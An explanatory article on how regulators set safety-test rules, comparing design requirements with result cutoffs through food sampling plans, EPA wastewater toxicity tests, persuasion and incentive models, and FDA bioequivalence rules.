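# Regulating test design versus regulating test outcomes

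## Two kinds of rule for a safety test

Many safety regulators base their decisions on tests run by the applicant (the company seeking approval) or by a laboratory it pays. Drug companies conduct the trials of their own drugs, food manufacturers sample their own production lines, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their own models for dangerous abilities. The applicant usually knows the product better than the regulator does, and it gains if the product passes.

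A regulator can write two kinds of rule for a safety test. A *design requirement* fixes how the applicant must do the test, including the number of samples, the duration, the range of conditions and the effort. An example is "test at least ten packs from the batch". A *result cutoff* fixes what the reported result must be for the product to pass, for example "no pack may contain *Listeria*". Real rules often include both. In the EU, *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005* (2005), which food businesses apply to their own products, set both for ready-to-eat infant food. It required ten sample units, with no *Listeria monocytogenes* in 25 grams of any of them.

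### Ten samples, no positives

Quality engineers write such a plan as (n, c), where n is the number of units tested and c is the largest number of bad results that still counts as a pass. The infant-food plan is (10, 0). Suppose that a fraction p of all units is bad, that the batch is large, and that the tester draws units at random. The chance of passing is then a sum of binomial terms, which NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, gives as:

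P(pass) = Σ (d = 0 to c) of [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

Each term is the probability of finding exactly d bad units. When c = 0, the only term is (1 − p)^n. If a tenth of the packs are contaminated, the batch passes with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35.

That outcome is a *false pass*, the approval of a product that is unsafe or ineffective. A *false failure* is the rejection of a product that is good enough. Engineers call the probability of a false pass the consumer's risk and the probability of a false failure the producer's risk. Under the Commission's regulation, the safety of infant food is meant to depend mainly on hygiene controls in the factory, and sampling is a check on those controls. A false-pass risk of one in three is therefore less alarming than it would be if sampling were the main safeguard.

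For *Salmonella* in dried infant formula, the same regulation keeps the cutoff at zero positives but raises the sample to thirty units. A batch with a tenth of its units contaminated would then pass about 4% of the time. The strictness of a "no positives" rule therefore depends on the sample size, ranging here from lenient with ten units to fairly demanding with thirty.

Changing the cutoff without changing the sample size makes one error rarer and the other more common. NIST gives the example of testing 52 units and passing the product if at most three are bad. A product with 1% bad units then passes 99.8% of the time, and one with 10% bad units passes 22% of the time. Lowering the cutoff from three to zero cuts the 22% to 0.4%, but the product with 1% bad units then passes only 59% of the time. Making both errors rarer requires testing more units.

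### Estimates, bounds and power

If all ten packs tested are clean, the observed contamination rate is zero. This is the *point estimate*, the single best value computed from the data. A *confidence bound*, unlike a point estimate, allows for chance in the sample. Over many repeated studies, the method for calculating a 95% upper bound on a failure rate gives a value at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. After ten clean trials the bound is about 26%, because a product with that failure rate would still pass all ten trials about one time in twenty.

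To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit p, the applicant needs n trials without a failure, where (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. A limit of 5% requires 59 trials, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048, and a limit of 1% requires 299. Cutting the limit to a fifth takes about five times as many trials, which is why very small risks are so hard to rule out by testing alone.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. The ten-pack test has a power of 0.65 against a contamination rate of 10% but only 0.10 against a rate of 1%, so a claim of "high power" is meaningless without a stated effect size. An applicant can raise power by using more samples or measurements that vary less between repetitions.

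### Three forms of result cutoff

A regulator can apply a cutoff to the point estimate, to a finding of "no significant difference", or to a confidence bound. The same product can pass under one of these rules and fail under another.

American wastewater regulation has had all three. Under the federal permit programme, dischargers test their own effluent on living things: a laboratory keeps water fleas or minnows in diluted wastewater, keeps others in clean control water, and compares survival, growth or reproduction. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the options:

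- The point-estimate rule uses the concentration at which the animals' response falls 25% below the control. The effluent fails if that concentration is lower than the one the permit specifies for the receiving stream.
- The no-significant-difference rule uses the highest tested concentration at which a statistical test finds no difference from the control. The effluent fails if the permit's concentration is higher than that.
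- The Test of Significant Toxicity, which EPA added in 2010, starts from the presumption that the effluent is toxic. The discharger must show that the response at the permit's concentration is more than a set fraction of the control response, 75% in tests of chronic toxicity and 80% in tests of acute toxicity. The gap between that fraction and 100% is the *margin*, the largest difference that the regulator will accept.

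The new test subtracts 0.75 times the control mean from the effluent mean, then divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. The effluent passes if the result exceeds a critical value. This is equivalent to requiring the lower confidence bound on the difference to be above zero.

Suppose water fleas in clean water average 20 young each and those in the effluent average 17, a reduction of 15%, with a standard deviation of 7 in both groups. The table applies each form to this hypothetical result, with 10 and then 40 replicates per group, to show how far the forms can diverge. The middle column simplifies EPA's procedure to a single comparison at the 5% level, and the last column uses the 20% false-pass rate that EPA recommends for this species.

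| Replicates per group | Point estimate: reduction under 25% | No significant difference from control | Confidence bound: reduction under 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pass | Pass (t = 0.96; fails above 1.73) | Fail (t = 0.72; passes above 0.86) |
| 40 | Pass | Fail (t = 1.92; fails above 1.66) | Pass (t = 1.45; passes above 0.85) |

The effluent and the measured effect are the same in both rows. Under the point-estimate rule, sample size does not change the verdict on a given measurement, though a small sample makes the measurement more variable. Under the no-significant-difference rule, the discharger passes with the weak test and fails with the strong one, while the confidence-bound rule gives the opposite results.

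### Who has to prove what

The reversal comes from the burden of proof. An applicant who must show a benefit needs data that rule out "no benefit". A small or noisy trial rules out very little, so this applicant has a strong reason to seek more statistical power. A weak test helps an applicant who only has to avoid a detected harm, because the less the test can detect, the safer the product looks. This matters a good deal when the applicant can choose the test.

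EPA acknowledges that its older hypothesis test could pass a toxic effluent, because even a large difference between effluent and control is not statistically significant when replicates vary widely. The agency had limited false failures to 5% but set no limit on false passes. A regulator can fix such a rule by requiring a minimum statistical power, as the US Food and Drug Administration once did for generic drugs, or by shifting the burden of proof to the regulated party. EPA shifted the burden, and its training module (EPA, 2024) presents the effect on incentives as an advantage: if the effluent is not toxic, better data can only help the discharger prove it.

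Not all dischargers welcomed the change. A conference paper, *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk*, argues that presuming toxicity until the discharger proves otherwise produces more false permit violations than the older methods. The objection has force for noisy tests, as the top row of the table suggests. EPA had tried to limit false violations by accepting fairly high false-pass rates, between 5% and 25% depending on the species and method. It chose these rates so that an effluent with an effect of 10% or less would fail no more than 5% of the time.

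In August 2025 a California appeal court barred the state from requiring the new test in federal discharge permits, according to the legal blog CEQA Developments' *Fifth District Holds State Water Board's Adoption of Regulations Requiring New Test* (2025). The court read the federal rules as authorising only the two older endpoints. It also raised the opposite complaint, noting that many samples that fail under those endpoints would pass under the new test. The state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case, according to the law firm GMSR's summary, *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd*. Both complaints can be right, because a confidence-bound rule with a margin is harsher than a no-significant-difference rule when the test is imprecise, and more lenient when the test is precise enough to detect trivial differences.

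Reversing the burden of proof also makes the vocabulary confusing. EPA uses "false positive" for a clean effluent that fails, whereas in a trial of whether a drug works, it means a useless drug that passes. "Power" also changes meaning under the new test, where EPA defines it as the probability of correctly clearing an acceptable effluent. The terms "false pass" and "false failure" keep their meanings regardless of who has the burden of proof.

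### Why a good applicant wants more data

Under the infant-food rule, testing more packs can only lower an applicant's chance of passing, because no failures are allowed however many packs it tests. A product with a true failure rate of 1% passes 90% of the time with ten samples and 74% with thirty. The Commission's sampling plans are a minimum when a business is judging a particular batch, but the business has little reason to test more than that.

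A confidence-bound rule allows more failures as the sample grows. Suppose the applicant must show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and the true rate is 1%. The smallest plans that meet the rule, and this applicant's chance of passing under each, are:

| Trials (n) | Failures allowed (c) | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
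| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

With the minimum of 59 trials, a product five times better than the limit still fails nearly half the time. Tripling the sample almost removes that risk. A product whose true rate is exactly at the 5% limit gains nothing from a larger sample, since it passes about 5% of the time, and never more, under every plan in the table. A product worse than the limit becomes less likely to pass as the sample grows. The applicant has to fix n and c before starting, because adding trials after each failure until the product passes would give it several chances at a test designed for one. EPA similarly says that wastewater dischargers must set the number of replicates before a test begins, and that nobody should choose the statistical method once it is under way.

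Nuclear engineers use the same sample sizes. To show that a reactor's fuel would stay below 2,200 °F in a loss-of-coolant accident, they run a computer simulation many times with randomly varied inputs. If the hottest of 59 runs is under the limit, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such simulated accidents would stay under it. With 93 runs, they may use the second hottest. In *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* (2015), Shockling drew 10,000 mock analyses of each size from a database of past results at the reactor maker Westinghouse. In that database, 95% of the results were below 1,771 °F. Analyses with 59 runs estimated this threshold at 1,921 °F on average, and analyses with 181 runs at 1,839 °F. About 5% of the analyses at every size underestimated it, but the underestimates were smaller with larger samples. Shockling concludes that the regulator and the plant operator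 both prefer more runs, the regulator to avoid bad underestimates and the operator to avoid needless restrictions.

Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, see less need for the larger samples in licensing, where the most extreme value from 59 runs is already conservative. That holds for a plant well below the limit, but a plant close to the limit may fail only because that value is an overestimate, and the extra runs are probably worthwhile for its operator.

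The weakness discussed so far is noise from small samples and erratic measurements. A test can also be blunt, meaning that it hides a real difference however often the applicant repeats it. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, discuss trials in which a company must show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a margin. These trials use a confidence bound, so a tiny trial fails. Yet they warn that such trials "tend to reward the careless". In their extreme example, a botched randomisation gives half the patients in each group the new drug and half the old one. The groups then do equally well however the drugs compare, and the new drug very probably passes.

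A larger trial with the same mistake would only be more likely to pass. Poor *elicitation* causes a very similar problem in AI testing. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. A developer who neglects it can run thousands of trials and report a very tight bound on an ability that the test never brought out. Narrow *coverage*, where a test includes only a few of the relevant tasks or uses, misleads in a similar way. A cutoff on the reported result corrects for neither problem, even with a confidence bound, so a regulator who worries about them needs design requirements beyond sample size.

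## How an applicant responds to each rule: a worked model

An applicant who can choose the test will choose it with the approval decision in mind. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard economic model of this choice. Its example is a prosecutor who decides which investigation to run, must report the full outcome, and wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The numbers in that example also work for an applicant facing a regulator.

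Suppose 30% of products of a certain kind are safe, and neither the applicant nor the regulator knows whether the applicant's product is one of them. The regulator considers a wrong approval and a wrong rejection equally bad, so it approves any product that is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no test, it rejects every product, but with a perfect test it approves the 30% that are safe.

The applicant can do better than that. It wants every safe product to pass, which costs no credibility, and then as many unsafe products as it can add while a pass remains just convincing. If z is the share of unsafe products that pass, Bayes' rule gives

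P(safe | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7z)

This equals one half when z = 3/7. Out of 100 products, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones then pass, and the regulator approves all 60, even though it knows exactly how the applicant designed the test. The regulator gains nothing from the testing, because it decides correctly on 70 of the 100 products, as many as if it had rejected them all.

The model assumes that both sides start from the same 30% prior, and that the regulator sees both the test's design and its full result. The applicant can build any test at no cost. The regulator cannot commit to a stricter standard in advance, so it approves whenever approval looks at least as good as rejection after seeing the result. Both rules below require dropping this last assumption.

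### Two rules that lead to the same test

Suppose the regulator adds a design requirement that the test must catch at least 80% of unsafe products. The applicant picks the weakest test allowed, with z = 0.2. Of 100 products, 30 safe and 14 unsafe ones pass. Approvals fall from 60 to 44, and a product that passes is now 68% likely to be safe.

Alternatively, the regulator could leave the design free and raise the cutoff, approving only products that the evidence shows to be at least 68% likely to be safe. The applicant again passes every safe product and adds unsafe ones until a pass only just meets the cutoff. That happens at z = 0.2, so it builds the same test. For a starting probability p and a cutoff m, the applicant's choice is

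z = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − m) / m]

a formula that Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, use for the same example. Each cutoff corresponds to one minimum catch rate:

| Cutoff: required probability of safety | Equivalent design requirement: unsafe products caught | Approvals per 100 products |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 60 |
| 68% | 80% | 44 |
| 90% | 95% | 33 |
| 95% | 98% | 32 |

In this model, the two instruments are equivalent, and both depend on the regulator keeping its word. If a test caught only 60% of unsafe products, a product that passed would be 52% likely to be safe, and a regulator free to reconsider would approve it.

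The effect of a minimum standard extends beyond the two-outcome example. In *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, Augias and Uhe (2025) study a sender who can reveal or conceal a range of possible facts. If the sender's payoff is an S-shaped function of the receiver's average estimate, raising the minimum informativeness shrinks the range of facts the sender conceals.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

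The formula uses p, the starting probability that a product is safe, to convert a cutoff into a catch rate, so the result depends on whose estimate of p is used. If the regulator uses its own 30%, the applicant's optimism makes no difference. But suppose the applicant persuades the regulator that half of such products are safe. A test that passes 47% of unsafe products then meets the 68% cutoff, and if the true share is 30%, a product that passes is only 48% likely to be safe. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies disagreements of this kind, and its examples include a drug company's choice of animal tests.

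An 80% catch rate doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of p, so a design requirement is harder for an applicant to argue down. But p still affects how far a pass can be trusted. If only 10% of products are safe, a product that passes the 80% test is just 36% likely to be safe. A regulator therefore still needs some estimate of p to decide how high to set the requirement.

**Cutoffs that ignore the design.** Regulators usually apply a cutoff to a reported number, such as a score or a count of failures, rather than to a probability of safety. If the rule ignores how the applicant produced that number, the applicant's best test is one that every product passes. All 100 products then win approval, including the 70 unsafe ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's regulator avoids this because it sees the design and discounts the result accordingly. Requiring a confidence bound would not solve the problem,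 because the bound corrects only for a small sample.

**Hidden repetition.** Suppose the applicant meets the 80% requirement but runs the test several times and reports only the best result. If the errors are independent, an unsafe product passes at least one of k tries with probability 1 − 0.8^k:

| Tries, best one reported | Unsafe products that pass | All products approved | Chance that an approved product is safe |
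|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 2 | 36% | 55% | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 64% | 47% |
| 5 | 67% | 77% | 39% |

By the third try, approvals no longer meet even the original 50% standard. Neither instrument catches the problem, because the reported test has an acceptable design and an acceptable result. Repetition helps the applicant less if the errors are not independent. A test that always misses the same unsafe products passes them the first time, so repeating it gets no more of them approved.

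The usual remedy is *pre-registration*, in which the applicant files its plan before testing begins and reports every registered test. This restores Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumption of full reporting. It also makes the extra tries useful to the regulator, because an unsafe product would pass all five independent tests only about three times in 10,000. The regulator must be able to detect unregistered tests, which is easier for a trial in fifty hospitals than for one that runs overnight on the applicant's own computers. Without registration, the regulator could require a lower false-pass rate to allow for repetition (4.4% per try would keep the chance of at least one false pass in five tries at 20%), but it would have to guess the number of tries.

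The 80% catch rate is a power requirement, and it works because the model has only one kind of unsafe product. Real harms vary in size, so a rule that demands "80% power" without naming an effect size lets the applicant decide how large a harm the test should detect. Under the standard planning ratio given in *Relevant significance?* (Senn, 2025), the planned effect must be 2.8 times its standard error for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The sample needed therefore falls with the square of the planned effect. If measurements have a standard deviation of 10, detecting a difference of 5 takes about 63 subjects per group, and a difference of 10 takes about 16.

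An applicant who plans for the larger difference meets the rule with a quarter of the subjects. The smaller trial has only about 29% power against a difference of 5, so if the product does that much harm, the trial fails to detect it about seven times in ten. This suits an applicant who only has to avoid a detected harm. The regulator can fix this by setting the effect size as well as the power.

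### Deterring applicants who know the product is bad

In the persuasion model, testing is free and the applicant knows no more about the product than the regulator does. Tetenov's *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014) drops both assumptions. The applicant knows how good its product is and pays for a trial before seeing any data. The regulator announces its rule in advance and can only approve or reject.

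Suppose the trial costs c, approval is worth b, and a worthless product passes with probability α, the significance level. An applicant who knows that its product is worthless expects to make αb − c. If the regulator sets α just below c/b, this amount is negative and the applicant stays away. A harmful product passes even less often, so its owner stays away too. Applicants with good enough products still expect to profit from the trial. The significance level works as a deterrent, and its proper value depends on costs and profits, so the conventional 5% has no special role. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends the same limit for applicants who have private beliefs about their product but are not certain, and adds that the regulator can learn something about those beliefs from the decision to run a trial.

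Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates the highest significance level that would deter a company from testing a worthless new drug. Phase III trials, the last and largest before approval, cost $119.2 million on average, and an average approved drug earned roughly $802 million. The ratio is 14.9%, so a 5% test would be more than strict enough for the average drug if approval depended on a single trial. The best-selling tenth of drugs had sales 5.5 times the average. If their trials cost the average amount, the level falls to 2.7%, and a 5% test would not deter a company that expected its worthless drug to sell that well if approved.

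The result assumes that the applicant is risk-neutral and that the regulator knows c and b. The rule is designed for a pessimistic regulator who thinks the supply of bad proposals is almost unlimited. Tetenov proves that a regulator with a definite estimate of how many good products exist should be somewhat more lenient, approving a few slightly bad products so that good ones pass more often.

An applicant that is unsure about its own product can also act against the public's interest if the product has a small chance of a large payoff. In one of Tetenov's examples, the applicant thinks its product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be very good. Approval would earn it nothing if the product is harmful, and ten times as much as approval of an ineffective product if it is very good. The applicant runs the trial because it expects a profit, but the expected result for the public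 is a loss.

When trials are costly, a strict enough threshold also makes hidden repetition unprofitable for the owner of a worthless product. If the owner keeps paying for trials until one succeeds or it gives up, its expected profit is (b − c/α) multiplied by the chance of ever passing. This is negative whenever α is below c/b, however many trials the owner allows itself, so repetition is profitable only if a single trial is. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) notes that a good threshold discourages selective reporting only to the extent that collecting data is expensive.

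### A required sample size changes the cutoff that deters

Larger samples cost more, so a design requirement raises c and with it the highest significance level that still deters. Suppose a trial costs $1 million plus $20,000 per participant, and approval is worth $200 million. Half the participants receive the product, and a good product improves the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations. The table sets the significance level at c/b for each sample size:

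| Participants | Trial cost | Level that deters | Chance that the good product passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 1.5% | 12% |
| 400 | $9 million | 4.5% | 62% |
| 1,000 | $21 million | 10.5% | 97% |

The larger trial helps the good product because it is more precise and because its higher cost allows a more lenient cutoff. The product's owner would willingly pay the extra $18 million. If the regulator keeps the cutoff at 5% for every trial size, a worthless product has an expected gain of $10 million before trial costs. A 100-person trial then leaves its owner $7 million ahead, and the test deters the owner only when it has more than 450 participants. A minimum sample size can therefore make an ineffective cutoff effective without changing the cutoff.

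When applicants choose their own trial design, a level based on the cost of the chosen design still deters those with bad products. But the regulator may do better by treating some designs more strictly, to push applicants towards others. Tetenov describes an extreme case in which applicants are certain about their products and can spend as much as they like. The regulator can then ignore the data and approve anyone who spends as much as a worthless product would earn if approved. Only owners of good products would spend that much, provided that approval is worth more to them. The deterrent effect therefore comes from the expense, whether or not it produces any information. How strict to be with each design remains largely open. Tetenov proves only that, when applicants choose between two designs and further assumptions about costs and payoffs hold, no other rule is better in every case than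 basing the level on cost.

### A cheap test and a very large gain

Now suppose that the test costs $100,000 and approval is worth $1 billion. To deter the owner of a worthless product, the significance level must be no higher than 0.01%. At the conventional 5%, the owner would expect $50 million from a $100,000 test and would have good reason to try again after a failure.

The regulator could respond with a much stricter cutoff. If a bad product is one that fails at least 5% of trials, requiring 59 trials without a failure limits its chance of passing to 5%, and requiring 180 limits it to 0.01%. The second cutoff is 500 times stricter but needs only about three times as many trials, so it may be practical where trials are cheap. However, it would also reject more good products. A product that fails 1% of the time would have only a 16% chance of completing 180 trials without a failure. A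 larger test plan that allowed some failures could pass more of these products.

This arithmetic covers only bad luck in sampling. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the whole test cannot detect the problem, perhaps because it leaves out the conditions in which the product fails. More trials of the same kind cannot bring the false-pass probability below about 1%, and at 1% the bad applicant still expects $10 million. The gamble remains attractive however strict the cutoff, so a result cutoff alone is a weak deterrent when tests are cheap and rewards are large. The regulator could require a far more expensive test, costing at least $50 million for a 5% level, and the money would be best spent on broader coverage or greater effort. It could also reduce the gain, for example by imposing penalties if an approved product proves unsafe.

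None of this deters an applicant that wrongly believes its product is safe. Such an applicant expects to pass, so it pays for the test.

### Letting the applicant decide when to stop

Fixed sampling plans forbid the applicant to add trials after a disappointing result. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show that a regulator that wants to allow this needs a reward scheme under which an applicant with a bad product cannot expect a profit, whatever rule it uses for stopping. When the reward comes at the end, the schemes that meet this condition are exactly those in which the reward divided by the entry cost is an *e-process*. An e-process is a running score of the evidence whose expected value, if the product is bad, is at most 1 whenever the applicant stops.

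A bad product reaches a score of a with probability at most 1/a. So if approval is worth b and entry costs c, the regulator can safely approve once the score reaches b/c. This threshold is the sequential counterpart of Tetenov's level.

A product counts as bad here if it fails 5% or more of its trials. One such score starts at 1, rises by 2.6% after each clean trial and halves after each failure. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, the gains and losses cancel on average. If the regulator approves at a score of 20, a bad product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it. The applicant needs 116 trials if all are clean and 144 if one fails, compared with 59 and 93 under the fixed plans. The test is longer, but the applicant can check the score after every trial and continue after a failure. A product with a true failure rate of 1% will eventually reach 20, after about 160 trials on average.

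The guarantee holds only if every trial counts towards the score. If an applicant could secretly discard a bad start and begin again without paying the entry cost, the problem of hidden repetition would return. Chugg and colleagues also assume a single upfront cost with no charge for further trials, so their result does not cover the sample-size costs in the previous example.

### When more data makes the applicant less careful

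More data helps the regulator judge a given test, but it may also change which test the applicant chooses. In Sood and Best's model, the regulator cannot see the test's design. It has a record of whether each past product passed and whether that product later proved safe. The regulator trusts a pass if at least half the passing products in the record were safe. The applicant chooses one design, which generates both the record and the new result.

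With only one or two cases on record, the applicant in the 30% example does best by passing everything, because the regulator cannot detect this from so short a record. With 100 cases, the applicant has to leave a margin for bad luck, so it passes only about 28% of unsafe products. With 10,000 cases, the record is more predictable and the applicant can pass about 40%, close to the 43% in Kamenica and Gentzkow's version. The regulator decides correctly about 80% of the time with 100 cases, compared with 70% as the record grows without limit. Sood and Best prove that the best record length for the regulator is finite.

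The sample in the model consists of past cases, not subjects in the current test, so the result is not an argument for small trials. For any fixed design, the regulator would still prefer a longer record. The result also depends on a naive regulator, who takes the record at face value without considering what design the applicant would have chosen. Regulators who can inspect the design should do so, which avoids the problem.

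### When the regulator does not know which tests are possible

A regulator that can commit in advance and knows the best available test need not accept a catch rate of 80%. It can announce that it will reject any product that hasn't been given that test. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) calls this "shoot-the-agent" and shows that it works if the regulator knows both what the applicant wants and which tests the applicant can run. But if the regulator overestimates what is possible, it rejects everything, including safe products with good evidence. Any demanding design requirement carries some of this risk.

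They propose a *quota rule*, under which the regulator decides in advance what share of products to approve and uses the evidence only to choose which ones. With a quota of 30 in 100, the regulator approves exactly the safe products if the test is perfect. If the applicant uses the 3/7 test, 60 products pass and the regulator approves half of them at random. The applicant gets 30 approvals either way, so it gains nothing by making the test less accurate.

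The applicant also needs some reason to prefer the better test. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the applicant partly shares the regulator's aims but also has a bias towards approval, which can be of any strength and does not depend on whether the product is safe. They also assume that both sides share a starting probability and can make binding commitments. Under these assumptions, a quota rule minimises the regulator's worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between its result and what it could have achieved had it known the applicant's preferences and available tests. If the applicant's preferences can depend on safety in any way, the best rule is still a quota, but one set for the least informative test the applicant might have. In the 30% example, if that test might be completely uninformative, the quota would be zero.

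A quota's weakness is that the regulator has to fill it, even if the applicant has no informative test. With a quota of 30, the regulator would then approve 30 products at random, about 21 of them unsafe. That might be tolerable if the risks are minor, but hardly if the products are dangerous.

Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, add a minimum standard under which the regulator never approves a product that is more likely to be unsafe than safe, even if this leaves the quota unfilled. The applicant in their model cares only about approval, and the regulator does not know how accurate the applicant's best test is. If 30% of products are safe, a test must be at least 70% accurate for a product that passes to meet the standard. Accuracy above 70% reduces approvals, since 42 products in 100 pass a 70% accurate test but only 34 pass a 90% accurate one. An applicant with the more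 accurate test therefore has reason to hide it or make it less accurate.

With the minimum standard alone, an applicant with the 90% test could blur it until 56 products passed, each only 50% likely to be safe. A quota of 36 removes most of that gain. The accurate test already passes 34 products, so the applicant blurs it only enough to pass two more, and each approved product is about 75% likely to be safe. The right quota depends on how capable the regulator expects applicants to be.

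Gan and Li show that such a combination is optimal for the regulator in this setting. They assume the regulator can commit, knows the odds of each level of capability, and can verify any test the applicant discloses. They also assume a more capable applicant can run every test a less capable one can, and that an applicant that is indifferent between tests picks the one the regulator prefers. The last assumption matters in practice because an applicant that is sure of its 36 approvals gains nothing from the extra work of a better test. If that work is expensive, the regulator would probably have to require the better test.

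## Generic drugs: a power rule replaced by a confidence-interval rule

Two tablets can contain the same dose of the same drug but deliver different amounts of it to the blood. Regulators began addressing the problem in the early 1970s, after reports of poisoning with digoxin, a heart drug. According to the review *Bioequivalence*, a British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased how much of the drug patients absorbed from its tablets.

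A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States must therefore show that its version is *bioequivalent* to the original. The law requires that the rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference" from those of the original. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual study. Healthy volunteers take a single dose of each product in random order, with a break between doses so the first can clear. Staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples per dose, and the applicant compares the products on total exposure over time and peak concentration.

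A generic maker hopes to find no difference from the brand-name drug, so a weak study could help it, just as one could help a wastewater discharger under EPA's older rules. FDA originally guarded against this by requiring a minimum level of statistical power.

### The power approach

The old rule, which the consultancy BEBAC dates to 1972, had two conditions. The products could not differ significantly in a standard test at the 5% level, and the study needed an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference of 20%. The first condition set a cutoff for the result, while the second worked much like a design requirement. But FDA could judge the power only after the study, because power depends on how much a volunteer's measurements vary from one dose to the next, and the applicant had to estimate that variation from the data.

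Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compared this rule with *two one-sided tests*. In that procedure, the applicant has to reject two claims, each at the 5% level: that the generic exceeds the original by the margin or more, and that it falls short by at least that much. This is equivalent to requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the margin.

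Let D be the observed difference, SE its standard error and M the margin. A generic passes if:

- Power approach: |D| ≤ t₀.₉₇₅ × SE, and SE is small enough for 80% power
- Two one-sided tests: |D| ≤ M − t₀.₉₅ × SE

The t terms are critical values from Student's t distribution, roughly 2.0 and 1.7 in a study of moderate size. A larger standard error increases the permitted difference under the power approach, until the study lacks the required power, but reduces it under two one-sided tests.

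Schuirmann, a statistician at FDA, worked through a case with a margin of 20 units and 10 degrees of freedom, which in this design means 12 volunteers. Suppose the observed difference is 10 units. With a standard error of 6, the power approach permits differences up to 13.4, so the generic passes. With a standard error of 2, it permits differences only up to 4.5, so the generic fails, even though this more precise study gives much stronger evidence that the true difference is less than 20 units.

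The two one-sided tests procedure reverses both decisions. With a standard error of 6, the 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 20.9, which extends past the margin, so the generic fails. With a standard error of 2, the interval runs from 6.4 to 13.6, and the generic passes. The data in the second case show a real difference between the products, but it is too small to matter under the chosen margin.

The table shows the chance of approval for a generic that truly differs from the original by 5 units, well inside the margin of 20. Every row is for a test with 42 volunteers, and the measurements get more precise from each row to the next.

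| Standard error | Power approach | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 90% |
| 2.5 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.25 | 3% | Over 99.9% |

The power approach's 80% requirement kept out the least precise studies. In Schuirmann's 12-volunteer case, no study with a standard error above 6.44 could pass, even if the two products gave identical averages. But the significance test gave applicants a reason to make their studies only just precise enough to meet the requirement.

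### False passes under each rule

Under the power approach, the chance of passing a generic whose true difference lies exactly at the margin depends on the study's precision. Schuirmann calculated that this false-pass rate peaks at 6.0% with 10 degrees of freedom, 9.6% with 40 and 11.9% with 100, and that the peak approaches 20% as the degrees of freedom grow. Many users of the approach had wrongly assumed that the rate was 5%, the level of the significance test. Others had wrongly put it at 20%, the complement of 80% power.

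The limit is 20% because a study with exactly 80% power fails to detect a generic at the margin 20% of the time. Small studies give poor estimates of variability, so some of these generics fail because the estimated power falls below 80% by chance. As the degrees of freedom increase, the estimate improves and these chance failures disappear.

For very precise studies, the power rule's false-pass rate falls almost to zero because the rule rejects nearly every generic with any real difference, including acceptable ones. When the standard error is an eighth of the margin, a generic whose true difference is 60% of the margin has almost no chance of passing under the power rule, but about a 93% chance under two one-sided tests.

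Two one-sided tests keep the false-pass rate at or below 5% for any sample size and any amount of variability. A generic that is really 20 units too high can pass only if a one-sided test at the 5% level wrongly rejects the hypothesis that it is at least 20 units too high. This happens 5% of the time when the true difference is exactly 20 units, and less often when it is larger. The generic must also pass the test at the lower limit, which can only reduce its chance of passing overall. The interval has 90% coverage, with 5% in each tail, because a product cannot be too high and too low at once.

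The power approach gives some acceptable generics a better chance of passing when precision is close to the minimum. Schuirmann shows that this advantage comes entirely from tolerating more false passes. With 40 degrees of freedom and the precision at which the power approach's false-pass rate peaks at 9.6%, two one-sided tests run at a level of 9.5% give every acceptable generic at least as good a chance of passing.

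He also rejected a rival procedure by the statisticians Hauck and Anderson, which passes more generics than two one-sided tests. It passes a product if the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests is small enough. A study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 would not rule out an excessive difference in either direction, but the rival procedure would pass the product because the p-values differ by only 0.04. Under two one-sided tests, a sufficiently imprecise study always fails, so the cutoff also sets a minimum standard of precision.

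### The rule today

FDA recommended two one-sided tests in 1992. Its current rule, set out in 2026 guidance, requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the products' average exposures to lie between 80.00% and 125.00%, and the same applies to peak concentrations. The limits are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, since 1/0.80 is 1.25. According to FDA's 2022 draft guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, the limits rest on a clinical judgement that products outside this range should not reach the market.

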